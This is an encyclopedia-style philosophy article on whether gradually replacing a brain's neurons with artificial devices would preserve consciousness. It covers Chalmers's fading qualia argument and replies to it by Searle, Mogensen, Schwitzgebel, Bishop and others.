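# Whether replacing a brain's neurons with artificial ones would preserve consciousness

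## The argument for replacing neurons and its premises

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment about whether consciousness depends on the material of the brain. In it, surgeons replace one neuron in a conscious person's brain with an artificial device that responds to incoming signals just as the neuron did. The person goes on talking and acting as before. The surgeons repeat the operation until no neurons are left. Defenders of the argument conclude that the person is still conscious at the end, and that a silicon brain could therefore have the same experiences as a biological one. Philosophers call this thesis substrate independence. David Chalmers gives the best-known version of the argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Some critics think the experience could disappear while the behaviour stayed the same, and others think that no artificial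 device could do a neuron's job.

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Branches called dendrites collect its input, and a long fibre called the axon carries its output. The cell keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When input pushes that voltage past a threshold, it rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to a synapse, a junction with another cell. The spike usually releases a chemical there that crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire its own spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. A human brain has on the order of a hundred billion neurons, along with glial cells, which support the neurons and have some influence on their signalling.

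In this debate, consciousness means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is when someone has a headache and presumably is not for a stone. The individual felt qualities, such as the throb of the headache or the look of red, are called qualia. Saying "my head hurts" does not show that the speaker feels anything, since a recording can say it too. Likewise, checking everything a patient says and does after their neurons are replaced would not settle whether the patient feels anything.

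Functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain, a belief or a desire is the role it plays in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to stop and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays that role. If a silicon state played the same role in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain. Early functionalists took the idea from computing, where a table can specify everything a machine does by listing the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Machines built in very different ways can follow the same table.

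### From the Chinese room to silicon neurons

The argument for replacing neurons came out of a debate about whether computers can understand. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that his answers pass for a Chinese speaker's. Since the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Many readers replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules, and so become the whole system, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle thought brains have causal powers that programs lack.

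In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's paper, Pylyshyn (1980) used neuron replacement to make Searle's appeal to causal powers look strange. If more and more of your brain cells were replaced with circuit chips that had the same input-output function, Pylyshyn wrote, then on Searle's view you would probably "keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn also challenged Searle to name the level at which the right material matters, whether cells, protein molecules or atoms, because someone could then simulate that level with the wrong material. The argument was about meaning and did not address felt experience.

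Steven Savitt returned to the case in the same journal in 1982, in a brief comment on Searle's reply to the "brain simulator", a program that reproduces the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, told the story at length. Surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi, tiny people who do the neurons' work, and let Fred go about his business for a few days between operations. After "a trillion or so operations" nothing of the original brain remains. Most of the homunculi have put away their tools for manipulating neurons and call out to each other the states their neurons would have been in. Others read Fred's input neurons and adjust his output neurons.

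In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered a version of the thought experiment that uses silicon chips and was not persuaded by it. He suggested that the patient's experience might shrink as the chips went in while outward behaviour stayed the same, or that the patient might slowly become paralysed. In 1995 Chalmers turned the thought experiment into an explicit argument about qualia, which required him to say exactly what the surgery is supposed to preserve.

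### What the surgery preserves

What it preserves is functional organisation, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. To specify one, on Chalmers's definition, is to specify a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and the dependency relations: how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components. With $s_i$ for the state of component $i$ and $x$ for the input, the relations for a system of $n$ components have the form

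$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \ldots, s_n(t), x(t)\big)$$

with a further rule for the outputs. The specification leaves open what the components are. A physical system realises the organisation if one can divide it into the right number of parts, with the right number of states each, so that the causal relations among the parts match the rules.

Any physical system's organisation can be described at many levels of detail. A brain could be described as just two components, one per hemisphere, but many things unlike a brain could share that organisation. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine the system's behavioural dispositions, meaning everything it would do in any possible circumstances. For the brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser one might be. If glial cells turn out to matter, they count as components too, and the surgeons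 replace them as well. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin might share a waking person's organisation but would not share their experiences. Systems that meet all these conditions are functional isomorphs. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences.

Behaviour alone sets the grain that Chalmers's clause requires, which creates a problem. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version of Ned Block's "Blockhead" case, in which a computer runs a human body from an enormous stack of spreadsheets. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory input, reads off the motor response, and opens whichever sheet the entry lists next. The body behaves exactly as it would have with its brain in place. Nothing in Chalmers's clause seems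 to stop us from treating a whole brain as a single component with an astronomical number of states, and at that grain the spreadsheets may well count as organised like the brain. Most functionalists would deny that the spreadsheets have a mind, because they think the wiring between input and output matters, though Pelczar argues that it does not. Chalmers avoids the problem in practice by staying at the level of neurons, and the replacement argument is best read as being about that level.

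### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument has these premises.

1. A graph of units captures what the brain does. One can describe the brain as nodes, each with an input-output rule, and edges that carry signals between them, and leave out nothing that makes a difference to behaviour.
2. Another material can copy each unit. For every neuron there could be a replacement unit with the same local behaviour, including the way that behaviour changes with learning.
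3. A brain of such copies behaves and reports as before.
4. A brain with the same organisation and the same reports has the same consciousness.

It follows that a person whose neurons have all been replaced with artificial ones is as conscious as before, and conscious of the same things.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. If the original brain and the brain of copies start in corresponding states and get the same sensory input, each copy receives the signals its neuron would have received, applies the same rule, moves to the corresponding state and sends on the same signals. The two brains are then still in corresponding states, and the same reasoning applies to every later moment. The same commands therefore reach the muscles, and the mouth says the same words, including "yes, I can still see the red". Real neurons are noisy, so the rules should give probabilities, and the brain of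 copies is then as likely as the original to do any given thing. If a patient came out of surgery slurring or confused, we should conclude that the graph had left something out or that the copies were poor.

Premise 1 is stricter than Chalmers's definition, which allows a component's state to depend on the states of all the other components, by any route. In a graph, a unit's state depends only on the units connected to it by an edge. If neurons also affect each other through the electric fields around them, or through chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, then a graph whose only edges are synapses is incomplete, and so is a replacement unit that copies only synaptic signalling. Experiments would have to determine whether neurons do this and how much it matters.

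Premise 4 is a different kind of claim, because the patient's behaviour is the same whether it is true or false, so no test of that behaviour can settle it. Opponents can say that the brain of copies would feel nothing (absent qualia), or that it would feel something different, perhaps blue where the original felt red (inverted qualia). Pelczar quotes Block on the motive for denying the premise. Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that it would be foolish to suppose this unimportant. This argument is fairly weak, because those systems share many other features that would count as important by the same reasoning. But it does put the burden on defenders of premise 4 to explain why the chemistry doesn't matter. Chalmers's main attempt is the fading qualia argument, which assumes that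 the brain of copies feels nothing and derives implausible consequences for the partly replaced brains in between.

Chalmers argues only that the laws of nature rule out an isomorph without experience. He allows that one may be conceivable, even logically possible, but this doesn't count against his claim, just as being able to conceive of a world without relativity doesn't count against Einstein's theory. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organisation determines experience as a matter of natural law, and leaves open whether experience is anything over and above the organisation.

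### Three claims that often run together

Much of the disagreement about neuron replacement comes from treating three separate claims as one. The *conditional claim* is that if a functional isomorph of a conscious brain exists, it is conscious in the same way. This is the principle of organisational invariance, and premise 4 depends on it. The *existence claim* is that the laws of nature permit an isomorph of the human brain that is not made of living tissue. Premises 1 and 2 together make roughly this claim. The *software claim* is that a digital computer simulating a brain would be conscious.

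Most of the objections that come to mind first are to the existence claim. One is that what a neuron does may be uncomputable, so no chip could do it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, and replies that if it is true, a silicon isomorph is impossible and silicon systems have no bearing on the principle, which concerns only isomorphs. The same reply answers Searle's example of the paralysed patient, because a brain that no longer controls the body has lost its original organisation. Another objection is that the hardware may not fit in the skull. Chalmers answers that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept invariance for those and reject it for the rest.

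All of this protects the conditional claim but also limits what follows from it. Mogensen (2025) notes in a footnote to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organisational invariance is consistent with there being no possible isomorphs except ones composed of "neurons, glia, and the like". The principle would then be true but would have no implications for silicon. To know whether the surgeons' patient survives as a conscious being, we also need the existence claim, which reflection on qualia cannot establish. Mogensen, however, criticises Chalmers's case for the conditional claim and takes no stand on whether inorganic isomorphs are possible.

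Two people can therefore have very different reasons for thinking that no silicon brain would be conscious. Pelczar contrasts Block with the philosopher Rosa Cao. Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its functional role, while Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else could play that role. A chip that did everything a neuron does would count against Cao's position but not Block's.

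Searle concluded that running a program is not sufficient by itself for a mind, and that an artefact with a mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. This leaves open whether silicon could be conscious. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible; it might also prove impossible, "but we certainly do not know that yet". In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he also denied having shown that only systems made of neurons can be conscious.

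The software claim also requires that a simulation have the brain's causal organisation, rather than only describe it. The surgery leaves a physical device for every neuron and a physical link for every connection between neurons. In an ordinary simulation, a processor works through a long list, updating numbers in memory that stand for neurons. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, by Chalmers, holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, state for state and transition for transition. A suitable computer might meet that standard. Chalmers extends the view to a single homunculus who does the work of every neuron in turn and keeps the records on paper. If the causal organisation is preserved in the marks on the paper, then on Chalmers's view the system has experiences, though the homunculus does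 not share them.

Much depends on that "if", and the surgical case does not support it, because the surgeons never take the network apart. Mogensen observes that many people who think material does not matter therefore believe that the right software could make a digital computer conscious. Someone could accept all four premises without drawing that conclusion, though it is a natural one. Integrated information theory gives a principled reason not to draw it, because it ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system. On that theory, a brain of artificial neurons can be conscious when a simulation of the same brain on a conventional computer is not.

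## The fading qualia argument, in which neurons are replaced one at a time

The fading qualia argument concerns patients partway through the replacement, who have both neurons and artificial substitutes in their heads, because nothing the finished patient says can support premise 4. Cuda's story about Fred already includes this stage. After the first operation, one homunculus does the work of one neuron, using a tool to read and adjust the neighbouring cells, and it is hard to believe that Fred has lost anything. Anyone who thinks that Fred is an unconscious robot once his last neuron has gone has to explain what happened to his consciousness along the way. Cuda addressed this challenge to physicalists such as Searle, who think that a mind needs the right kind of matter, and not to dualists, who think that the mind is not physical.

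### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers turns the challenge into a reductio, an argument that assumes the opposite of its conclusion and shows that something incredible follows. Suppose that absent qualia are possible under the actual laws of nature, so that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could feel nothing. Call the person Dave, as Mogensen does, and call the isomorph Robot. Suppose that Robot feels nothing because it is made of silicon. Dave is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, in the same seat with the same input, makes the same remarks about the uniforms but experiences nothing.

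A series of small changes connects the two. In the first, a single chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip processes them, and effectors convert the result into the signals the neuron would have sent. When surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron too, they can swap the transducers between the two chips for an ordinary digital link. As the patch of silicon grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge, and in the last case it plays no essential part anywhere. Every patient in the series is a functional isomorph of Dave.

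Dave is conscious and Robot is not, so consciousness must disappear somewhere in the series between them. Either one system has vivid experiences and the next has none, or experience dwindles over many steps before it disappears. Chalmers calls the first possibility suddenly disappearing qualia and the second fading qualia.

If qualia disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would eliminate a whole field of experience. The surgeons could switch the patient's experience of the basketball game off and on by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Any cut-off, such as half the brain or a quarter, would be arbitrary. The surgeons could also replace the critical neuron a few molecules at a time, and then changing just a few molecules would eliminate the experience. Chalmers thinks this would require brute discontinuities in the laws of nature, unlike any we find elsewhere.

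The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Joe, a patient about halfway through the replacement, would then have much weaker experiences than Dave. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to him. Chalmers insists only that experience loses its brightness and its fine distinctions before it vanishes, since otherwise they would all vanish at once. But Joe is Dave's isomorph, so he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and, if asked, claims to see every shade. If judging is a matter of how a system functions, Joe sincerely judges all of this to be true, even though he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

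Chalmers finds this consequence incredible. In the cases we know, a conscious being with the necessary concepts can judge its own experience fairly accurately, provided it is rational and paying attention. Experience does fade in ordinary life, but functioning fades with it. Someone falling asleep doesn't believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog, whose experience of colour is poorer than ours, is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, tells wavelengths apart as well as Dave does. Robot's false claims matter much less, because Chalmers is willing to grant that a system with no experience at all might make them. Joe is conscious and otherwise reasonable, so it is harder to accept that he could be so wrong about his own experience. Since Chalmers finds neither gradual nor sudden loss of experience credible, he concludes that Robot was conscious after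 all.

Chalmers offers this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. An opponent can still accept fading or sudden loss, along with its implausible consequences. The argument also leaves open what Robot's experience is like. If red slowly turned to blue along the series, a patient in the middle would still be right about how intense the colours were and how many shades there were, so no one would be in Joe's position. Chalmers addresses inverted qualia with a separate argument, in which a switch connects the patient's brain to either a neural circuit or its silicon copy.

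Although Chalmers's argument proceeds by small steps, it does not depend on the reasoning of a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. In that puzzle, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so one grain must be a heap. A sorites about neurons would say that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron in a conscious patient always leaves a conscious patient, and that Robot is therefore conscious. Chalmers never uses the middle premise. His argument allows that a single chip might take a patient from the last flicker of experience to none. He rejects the faint experience that would come before the flicker, and he does so because of Joe's error, which has nothing to do with the size of the steps. This seems right, but vagueness still matters because the argument treats "vivid", "faint" and "absent" as the only descriptions a patient could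 fit.

### Whether experience could stop all at once

Chalmers says little about the possibility that consciousness would disappear suddenly, and some critics think he should say more. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides imagines a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time until the rope fails and the vase smashes. Aides also cites the photoelectric effect, in which light frees an electron from a metal only above a certain frequency, although frequency varies continuously. If gradual changes can have abrupt effects in these cases, they might also have them in the brain.

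Chalmers anticipates something like the rope. In nonlinear systems a tiny change in one quantity can produce a large change in another, but the second quantity still passes through the values in between, and for experience the values in between are faded qualia. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) tried to get round this with an equation, which Mogensen discusses. Let $H$ be the vividness of experience, and let $L$ correspond to the number of active neurons:

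$$\dot{H} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

Vividness can settle at about 0.7 when $L$ is just above $-1/4$, but only at zero when $L$ is just below it. Two neighbours in the series could therefore end up with very different levels of vividness, and no patient would stay at a level in between. Mogensen replies that $H$ still falls continuously, and that the equation alone does not show whether it falls quickly or slowly. During the fall, the patient would be in Joe's position. Sebastián and Martínez also give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation.

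The rope analogy has a related weakness. A rope breaks because each fibre bears part of the load and the remaining ones eventually cannot bear it all. Someone who believes consciousness would be lost suddenly needs a similar explanation of what the last few neurons contributed. That contribution cannot show in how the brain works, since the argument assumes that the brain goes on working exactly as before. Aides has a stronger point in asking why laws of physics should tell us anything about qualia if, as Chalmers believes, nobody could predict qualia from physics.

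Chalmers's picture of experience blinking on and off is also less absurd than it sounds. Mogensen points out that normal experience may come in discrete frames with gaps between them, a hypothesis some neuroscientists take seriously. People would not notice the gaps because they would not be conscious during them. The arbitrariness of the cut-off is the stronger objection, and Mogensen also answers it, with an argument that depends on what makes a term vague.

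### Whether Joe could know, and whether he is well

In Searle's version of the story, the halfway patient finds that his experience is shrinking and that he has lost control of his behaviour. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they no longer have any effect on what he says.

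Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could support these beliefs. Amazement, the desire to cry out and the thought "I can't see anything" are new mental states. Unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, new mental states require some change in how the system works, but here the system works as it did before. The remaining neurons are among those that supported the old beliefs, and they still do what they always did. The chips can hardly support the new beliefs either, least of all on Searle's view. This is a good reply to Searle, who is not a dualist, but it does not answer someone who says that the old beliefs fade along with the experience.

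If Joe does have the old beliefs, he is badly wrong, and Chalmers has to explain why that is impossible. His principle covers only rational beings with no "functional pathology". It therefore exempts people with blindness denial, whose damaged belief-forming mechanisms lead them to insist that they can see. Chalmers says that Joe's mechanisms work as well as Dave's, since the two are functionally isomorphic. Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that this begs the question. On a natural reading, Joe does have a pathology, because his introspection is misfiring completely. He counts as healthy only if health is a matter of functional organisation, and someone who thinks that the material matters to consciousness has no reason to agree to that. Mogensen accepts the criticism, but adds that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case and that it would be no surprise if the argument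 could be repaired.

A simple model of introspection makes Joe's error look less bizarre. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, imagines an introspection module near the front of the brain that gets its input from the visual cortex at the back. Suppose a change at the back radically altered experience but left the signals to the front exactly as they were. It would be no surprise if the module missed the change. Schwitzgebel directs this at the argument about the switch, but the same module would mislead Joe even though nothing was wrong with his reasoning. Schwitzgebel says the model is too simple, and a defender of Chalmers would add that it puts experience and knowledge of experience in different places, when whether they can be separated is the point in dispute.

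The philosophy blog Vacchablogga compares Chalmers's principle, that rational beings without functional pathology cannot be systematically out of touch with their experiences, with a more modest one that covers only such beings who are, and always have been, made of what humans are made of. Only Chalmers's principle rules out Joe's position, but every human whose introspection has been checked fits both principles equally well. Performing the surgery would not help decide between them, because the patient will report that nothing has changed whichever principle is true. The patient might learn something during the operation but could not retain it afterward. Chalmers's principle is simpler, but if that is the reason to accept it, one could argue from simplicity to functionalism directly, without the surgery.

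The principle also doesn't follow from anything more general about rationality. If someone had put your brain in a vat last night and fed it convincing signals, you would now be wrong about nearly everything around you but no less rational. Rational beings can be wrong about most of the world because most of the world does not depend on how their minds function. Experience would be an exception if it depended entirely on how the mind functions, but that is what the argument is supposed to establish.

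The best support for Chalmers's principle may be that rejecting it casts doubt on what we know of our own experience. If a rational being can be systematically wrong about its experience because of what it is made of, it is unclear how we could know that we are not such beings ourselves. Evolution could not have guarded against this error, since natural selection cannot favour one of two creatures that behave identically. Vacchablogga concludes that anyone working on a theory of consciousness has a practical reason to assume the principle, because such work has to start from what we know of our own experience. But this is not evidence that the principle is true. A company might have to assume something about a drug's chemistry to have any hope of developing it, but that need would be a poor reason to take the drug. Similarly, the fading qualia argument should not persuade anyone to have their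 neurons replaced.

Schwitzgebel returned to the argument in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). He argues that Chalmers's argument is meant to convince people who are not yet sure that a silicon isomorph would be conscious. These people have no reason to trust Robot's "introspective" reports, since on their view there may be no experience behind them. So they should not be shocked if a patient who is half silicon introspects badly. Joe's case is implausible only to someone who already thinks that silicon can do what neurons do for self-knowledge as well as for behaviour.

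### Less experience, or no fact about it

The objections so far accept that Joe's experience differs from Dave's and dispute what he could know about it. Nick Bostrom instead suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but that there is less of it, in the sense that there is more pain when two people have a headache than when one does. On this view, Joe is right about the vivid red. Mogensen doubts that this is enough because of what happens at the end of the series. If less experience always means a smaller amount of the same quality, then Robot has some too, contrary to what the opponent of silicon consciousness claims. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then disappears, this is the sudden loss that Chalmers rejected, and Bostrom did not dispute that rejection.

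Mogensen's own answer is that there may be no fact about whether the patients in the middle are conscious. In the series from Dave to Robot, the early patients definitely have Dave's whole experience of the game. After many replacements, it becomes indeterminate whether the patient has that experience, and later patients definitely do not. Throughout the series, it is definitely false that the patient has any other experience, so no patient sees pale pink. Joe either has the full, loud, colourful experience or has none, and it is indeterminate which.

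Mogensen first sets this out on the assumption that vagueness creates truth-value gaps, sentences that are neither true nor false. On one theory of this kind, supervaluationism, there are many acceptable places to draw a sharp line for a vague word. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these lines, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On some versions, a sentence also has a degree of truth, which is greater the more of the lines make it true. Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum share of neural tissue a brain must have can acceptably be set anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, with the acceptable lines spread evenly over that range. "This is a brain" is then true of an organ that is 70 per cent neural and false of one that is 30 per cent neural. At 55 per cent it is true on three quarters of the lines, and at 45 per cent on one quarter.

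Apply this to "$X_i$ has $E$". The degree of truth falls little by little along the series, which gives a sense in which consciousness goes gradually. Yet for no particular number $i$ is it true that

$$X_i \text{ has } E \text{ and } X_{i+1} \text{ does not have } E$$

so nobody can point to the operation that ended Dave's experience. And no patient of whom we can truly say that they are conscious is wrong about what they feel. Joe will insist that he is definitely conscious, and this is a mistake. But Chalmers has already allowed that Robot could make a worse one, and the evidence that conscious people judge their experience accurately tells us nothing about people who are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

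Mogensen supports this view of patients in the middle by appealing to a biological theory of consciousness, on which being conscious is a certain kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Evidence suggests that conscious experience goes with activity that binds groups of neurons across the brain into one coherent whole. Suppose, then, that $E$ is one such pattern of brain activity, and that a different experience would have to be a different pattern. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern exactly, but makes it less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze statue of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone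 else.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find it intuitive that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen replies that there are few explicit arguments for this view and that evolution makes it hard to accept. Humans evolved from single-celled organisms through small changes, so if there are no borderline cases, then either one small change switched consciousness on, or everything is conscious, or nothing is. The term "brain activity" is also clearly vague, so someone who thinks that consciousness just is a kind of brain activity should expect consciousness to be vague too. An opponent who merely assumes that it isn't vague gives them no reason to abandon their theory.

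Suppose Joe has, or half has, a headache. If Mogensen is right, there may be no fact about whether it hurts, which is much harder to make sense of than there being no fact about whether a statue is bronze. We can describe the statue's borderline state completely from the outside, but with the headache we want to know what it is like for Joe. This difficulty doesn't refute Mogensen, since Chalmers's side needs an argument that consciousness has no borderline cases, not just the feeling that it can't have any. But it makes indeterminacy harder to accept as an alternative to fading than the formal account suggests.

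### If there are no gaps

According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. A heap, for example, stops being a heap at an exact number of grains. Joe's brain must then also stop being a brain at a particular operation, and if experience is brain activity, vivid experience stops there too. Supervaluationists face a milder version of the same problem. Wherever we draw the line, some operation takes Joe across it, so "there is an operation at which $E$ is lost" is true, although it isn't true of any particular operation that $E$ is lost there. Mogensen therefore also defends sudden loss directly.

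The defence rests on an analogy with handwriting. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until the sentence becomes illegible. An experience also has a content, which is how it presents the world as being, and something in the head that carries the content. Chips might degrade the carrier without changing the content. Every patient would then see the uniforms as bright red until the carrier failed altogether, and that would be no more mysterious than a sentence becoming illegible.

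Joe would then have nothing obvious to notice. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you mostly attend to the blue of the sky. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to become aware of anything in an experience besides its content. If so, someone could hardly be expected to notice the carrier of their experience decaying while its content stayed intact. This makes sudden loss much less arbitrary, because it explains how a complete and vivid content could depend on something that had been decaying for a long time.

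The analogy fits Joe's experience of the uniforms better than his headache. It is natural to say that an experience of red presents a red thing, but less natural to say that the awfulness of a headache lies in what it represents about one's head. If some of how a pain feels belongs to the carrier, then a decaying carrier may mean a duller pain, and Joe is again complaining of a pain much worse than the one he has. Mogensen's assumption allows for this, since it makes the carrier hard to notice regardless of which features of experience belong to it. But it is hard to explain someone's failure to notice that their agony has become a twinge by the difficulty of introspection.

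### Replacing the visual neurons first

Mogensen's answer depends on the patient never having a different experience from Dave's. This assumption seems safe if the surgeons choose neurons at random. But if they first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, and no others, a biological theorist would probably say that Joe still hears the crowd and feels the headache but sees nothing. Joe goes on praising the uniforms, so he is a conscious person who fails to notice that he has no visual experience, and the fading qualia argument applies again.

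To block this, Mogensen needs to assume neural holism, the view that activity encoding sound or pain produces experience only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that forms one coherent state. In Joe the larger pattern runs partly through silicon, so it may be indeterminate whether it is brain activity at all. If it is, Joe has the whole experience, including sight. If it is not, he has none of it, not even the noise of the crowd, although his neurons for hearing are intact. Neural holism does not imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex feel nothing, because their remaining activity belongs to a brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information but is made entirely of neurons.

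For a biological theorist, neural holism follows from phenomenal holism, a more familiar view on which each part of your experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole of your experience at that moment. This would explain why sights, sounds and pains that occur together always form one overall experience. Phenomenal holism also gets some support from the global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The view is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with caveats, and so cannot easily object to Mogensen's use of it.

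Other theories count against holism. On Victor Lamme's local recurrent processing theory, activity looping within regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If so, replacing the visual neurons could remove sight and leave hearing intact, and Mogensen's answer fails. But this local activity need not be available for report, so someone could have an experience they were unable to introspect without anything being wrong with them. Chalmers's principle about rational beings would then face a different objection. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers's argument fails either way, but allows that there may be a position between the two. Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against holism without relying on a local theory.

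Biological theorists can therefore respond in more than one way. Block, probably the most prominent of them, favours a local theory much like Lamme's and so cannot use Mogensen's answer. But Block does not need it, having already denied that introspection is as reliable as Chalmers requires. None of this is evidence that silicon cannot be conscious. Mogensen starts from a biological theory and shows that someone who holds it can explain the case of Joe, but does not show that the theory is true.

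### Bishop's clockwork robot

Another worry is that the argument proves too much. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) uses Chalmers's series against functionalism itself. It draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about what it takes to run a program. A wheel might cycle through three positions, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, unless someone applies a brake. A car's milometer counting from 1 to 6 goes through the same sequence as the unbraked wheel if we let 1 and 4 stand for $q_1$, 2 and 5 for $q_2$, and 3 and 6 for $q_3$. Putnam argued that nearly any physical object could be matched with a sequence in this way, since it is always passing into new states. If going through the right states were enough for experience, a rock would have as much experience as anything else.

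Chalmers answers that the milometer matches only one run of the wheel. The wheel would have stayed where it was if someone had applied the brake, and nothing in the milometer corresponds to that. A system implements a program only if it would also have gone into the right states given different input. Philosophers call facts about what would have happened counterfactuals.

Bishop tries to show that counterfactuals, meaning what a system would do if its input were different, cannot affect whether it is conscious. A robot, $R_1$, has the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being. It is looking at a red square and repeatedly reports the colour. Since the input is fixed, the robot's program takes one path through its possible states and never enters the others. Bishop imagines deleting the unused paths one at a time. The final robot, $R_2$, can only go through a single sequence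 of states and would keep reporting red whatever was put in front of it. If counterfactuals matter, $R_1$ sees red and $R_2$ sees nothing, so the experience of red must fade or disappear somewhere in between. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking some states that it was never going to enter. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what the robot sees, and concludes that $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same experience. It would follow that any rock whose states can be mapped onto the same sequence has that experience too. Bishop takes this to refute functionalism, which would attribute minds to far too many things.

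Bishop also argues that a robot can lose its sensitivity to the world and keep its experience. Suppose a fault in the camera link leaves the robot's image memory permanently showing a red square. The program reads the same numbers as before, so presumably the robot has the same experience, much like a person hallucinating red. This is true but does little to support Bishop's argument, because the damaged robot has lost only its connection with the scene. Its program would still respond differently if the numbers in the image memory were different, and Bishop's deletions remove that internal sensitivity.

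Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* quotes Chalmers's reply that the deletions also destroy the robot's beliefs. A system that would say "red" no matter what it was shown plausibly does not believe that it sees red. The fading qualia argument works only where beliefs stay the same while experience fades, so it does not apply to Bishop's series, where the two can disappear together. Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how mere sensitivity to what might have happened could affect consciousness, but adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could.

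Ron Chrisley, in the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), answers Bishop that counterfactual properties are part of ordinary causal explanation in physics. When we say that the brake stopped the wheel, we imply that the wheel would otherwise have turned. Even so, it would be odd if removing parts that never do anything could end consciousness. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses a related problem raised by Derek Shiller, in which a system might stop being conscious because something removes or suppresses the structures responsible for transitions that never occur. A functionalist could respond by requiring only that the states actually cause one another in the right way, regardless of what the system would have done otherwise. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) consider a biological version of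 the replay, asking whether a person's neurons would produce an experience again if experimenters recorded their spikes and played them back.

Mallah thinks that Chalmers's reply to Bishop concedes too much, because an opponent of functionalism can make the same reply. If Joe's beliefs fade as chips replace his neurons, even though his behaviour stays the same, then he is not massively mistaken about his experience, because he no longer has the beliefs that would be mistaken. Chalmers would answer that beliefs depend on functional organisation, which the chips preserve and Bishop's deletions do not. This is a real difference between the two series, and it should matter to anyone who accepts a functional account of belief and has doubts only about qualia. It will not persuade Searle, who denied from the start that running the right program could give a system understanding, or dualists who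 think that a zombie, a being with our organisation but no experience, would have no beliefs.

Chalmers's reply does not seem to cover an intermediate case, in which only a robot's visual system is replaced with clockwork and the parts that form beliefs about its experience are left intact. Those parts receive the same signals that the original visual system would have sent, so they form the same beliefs. If clockwork cannot produce visual experience, the robot falsely believes that it is having a visual experience.

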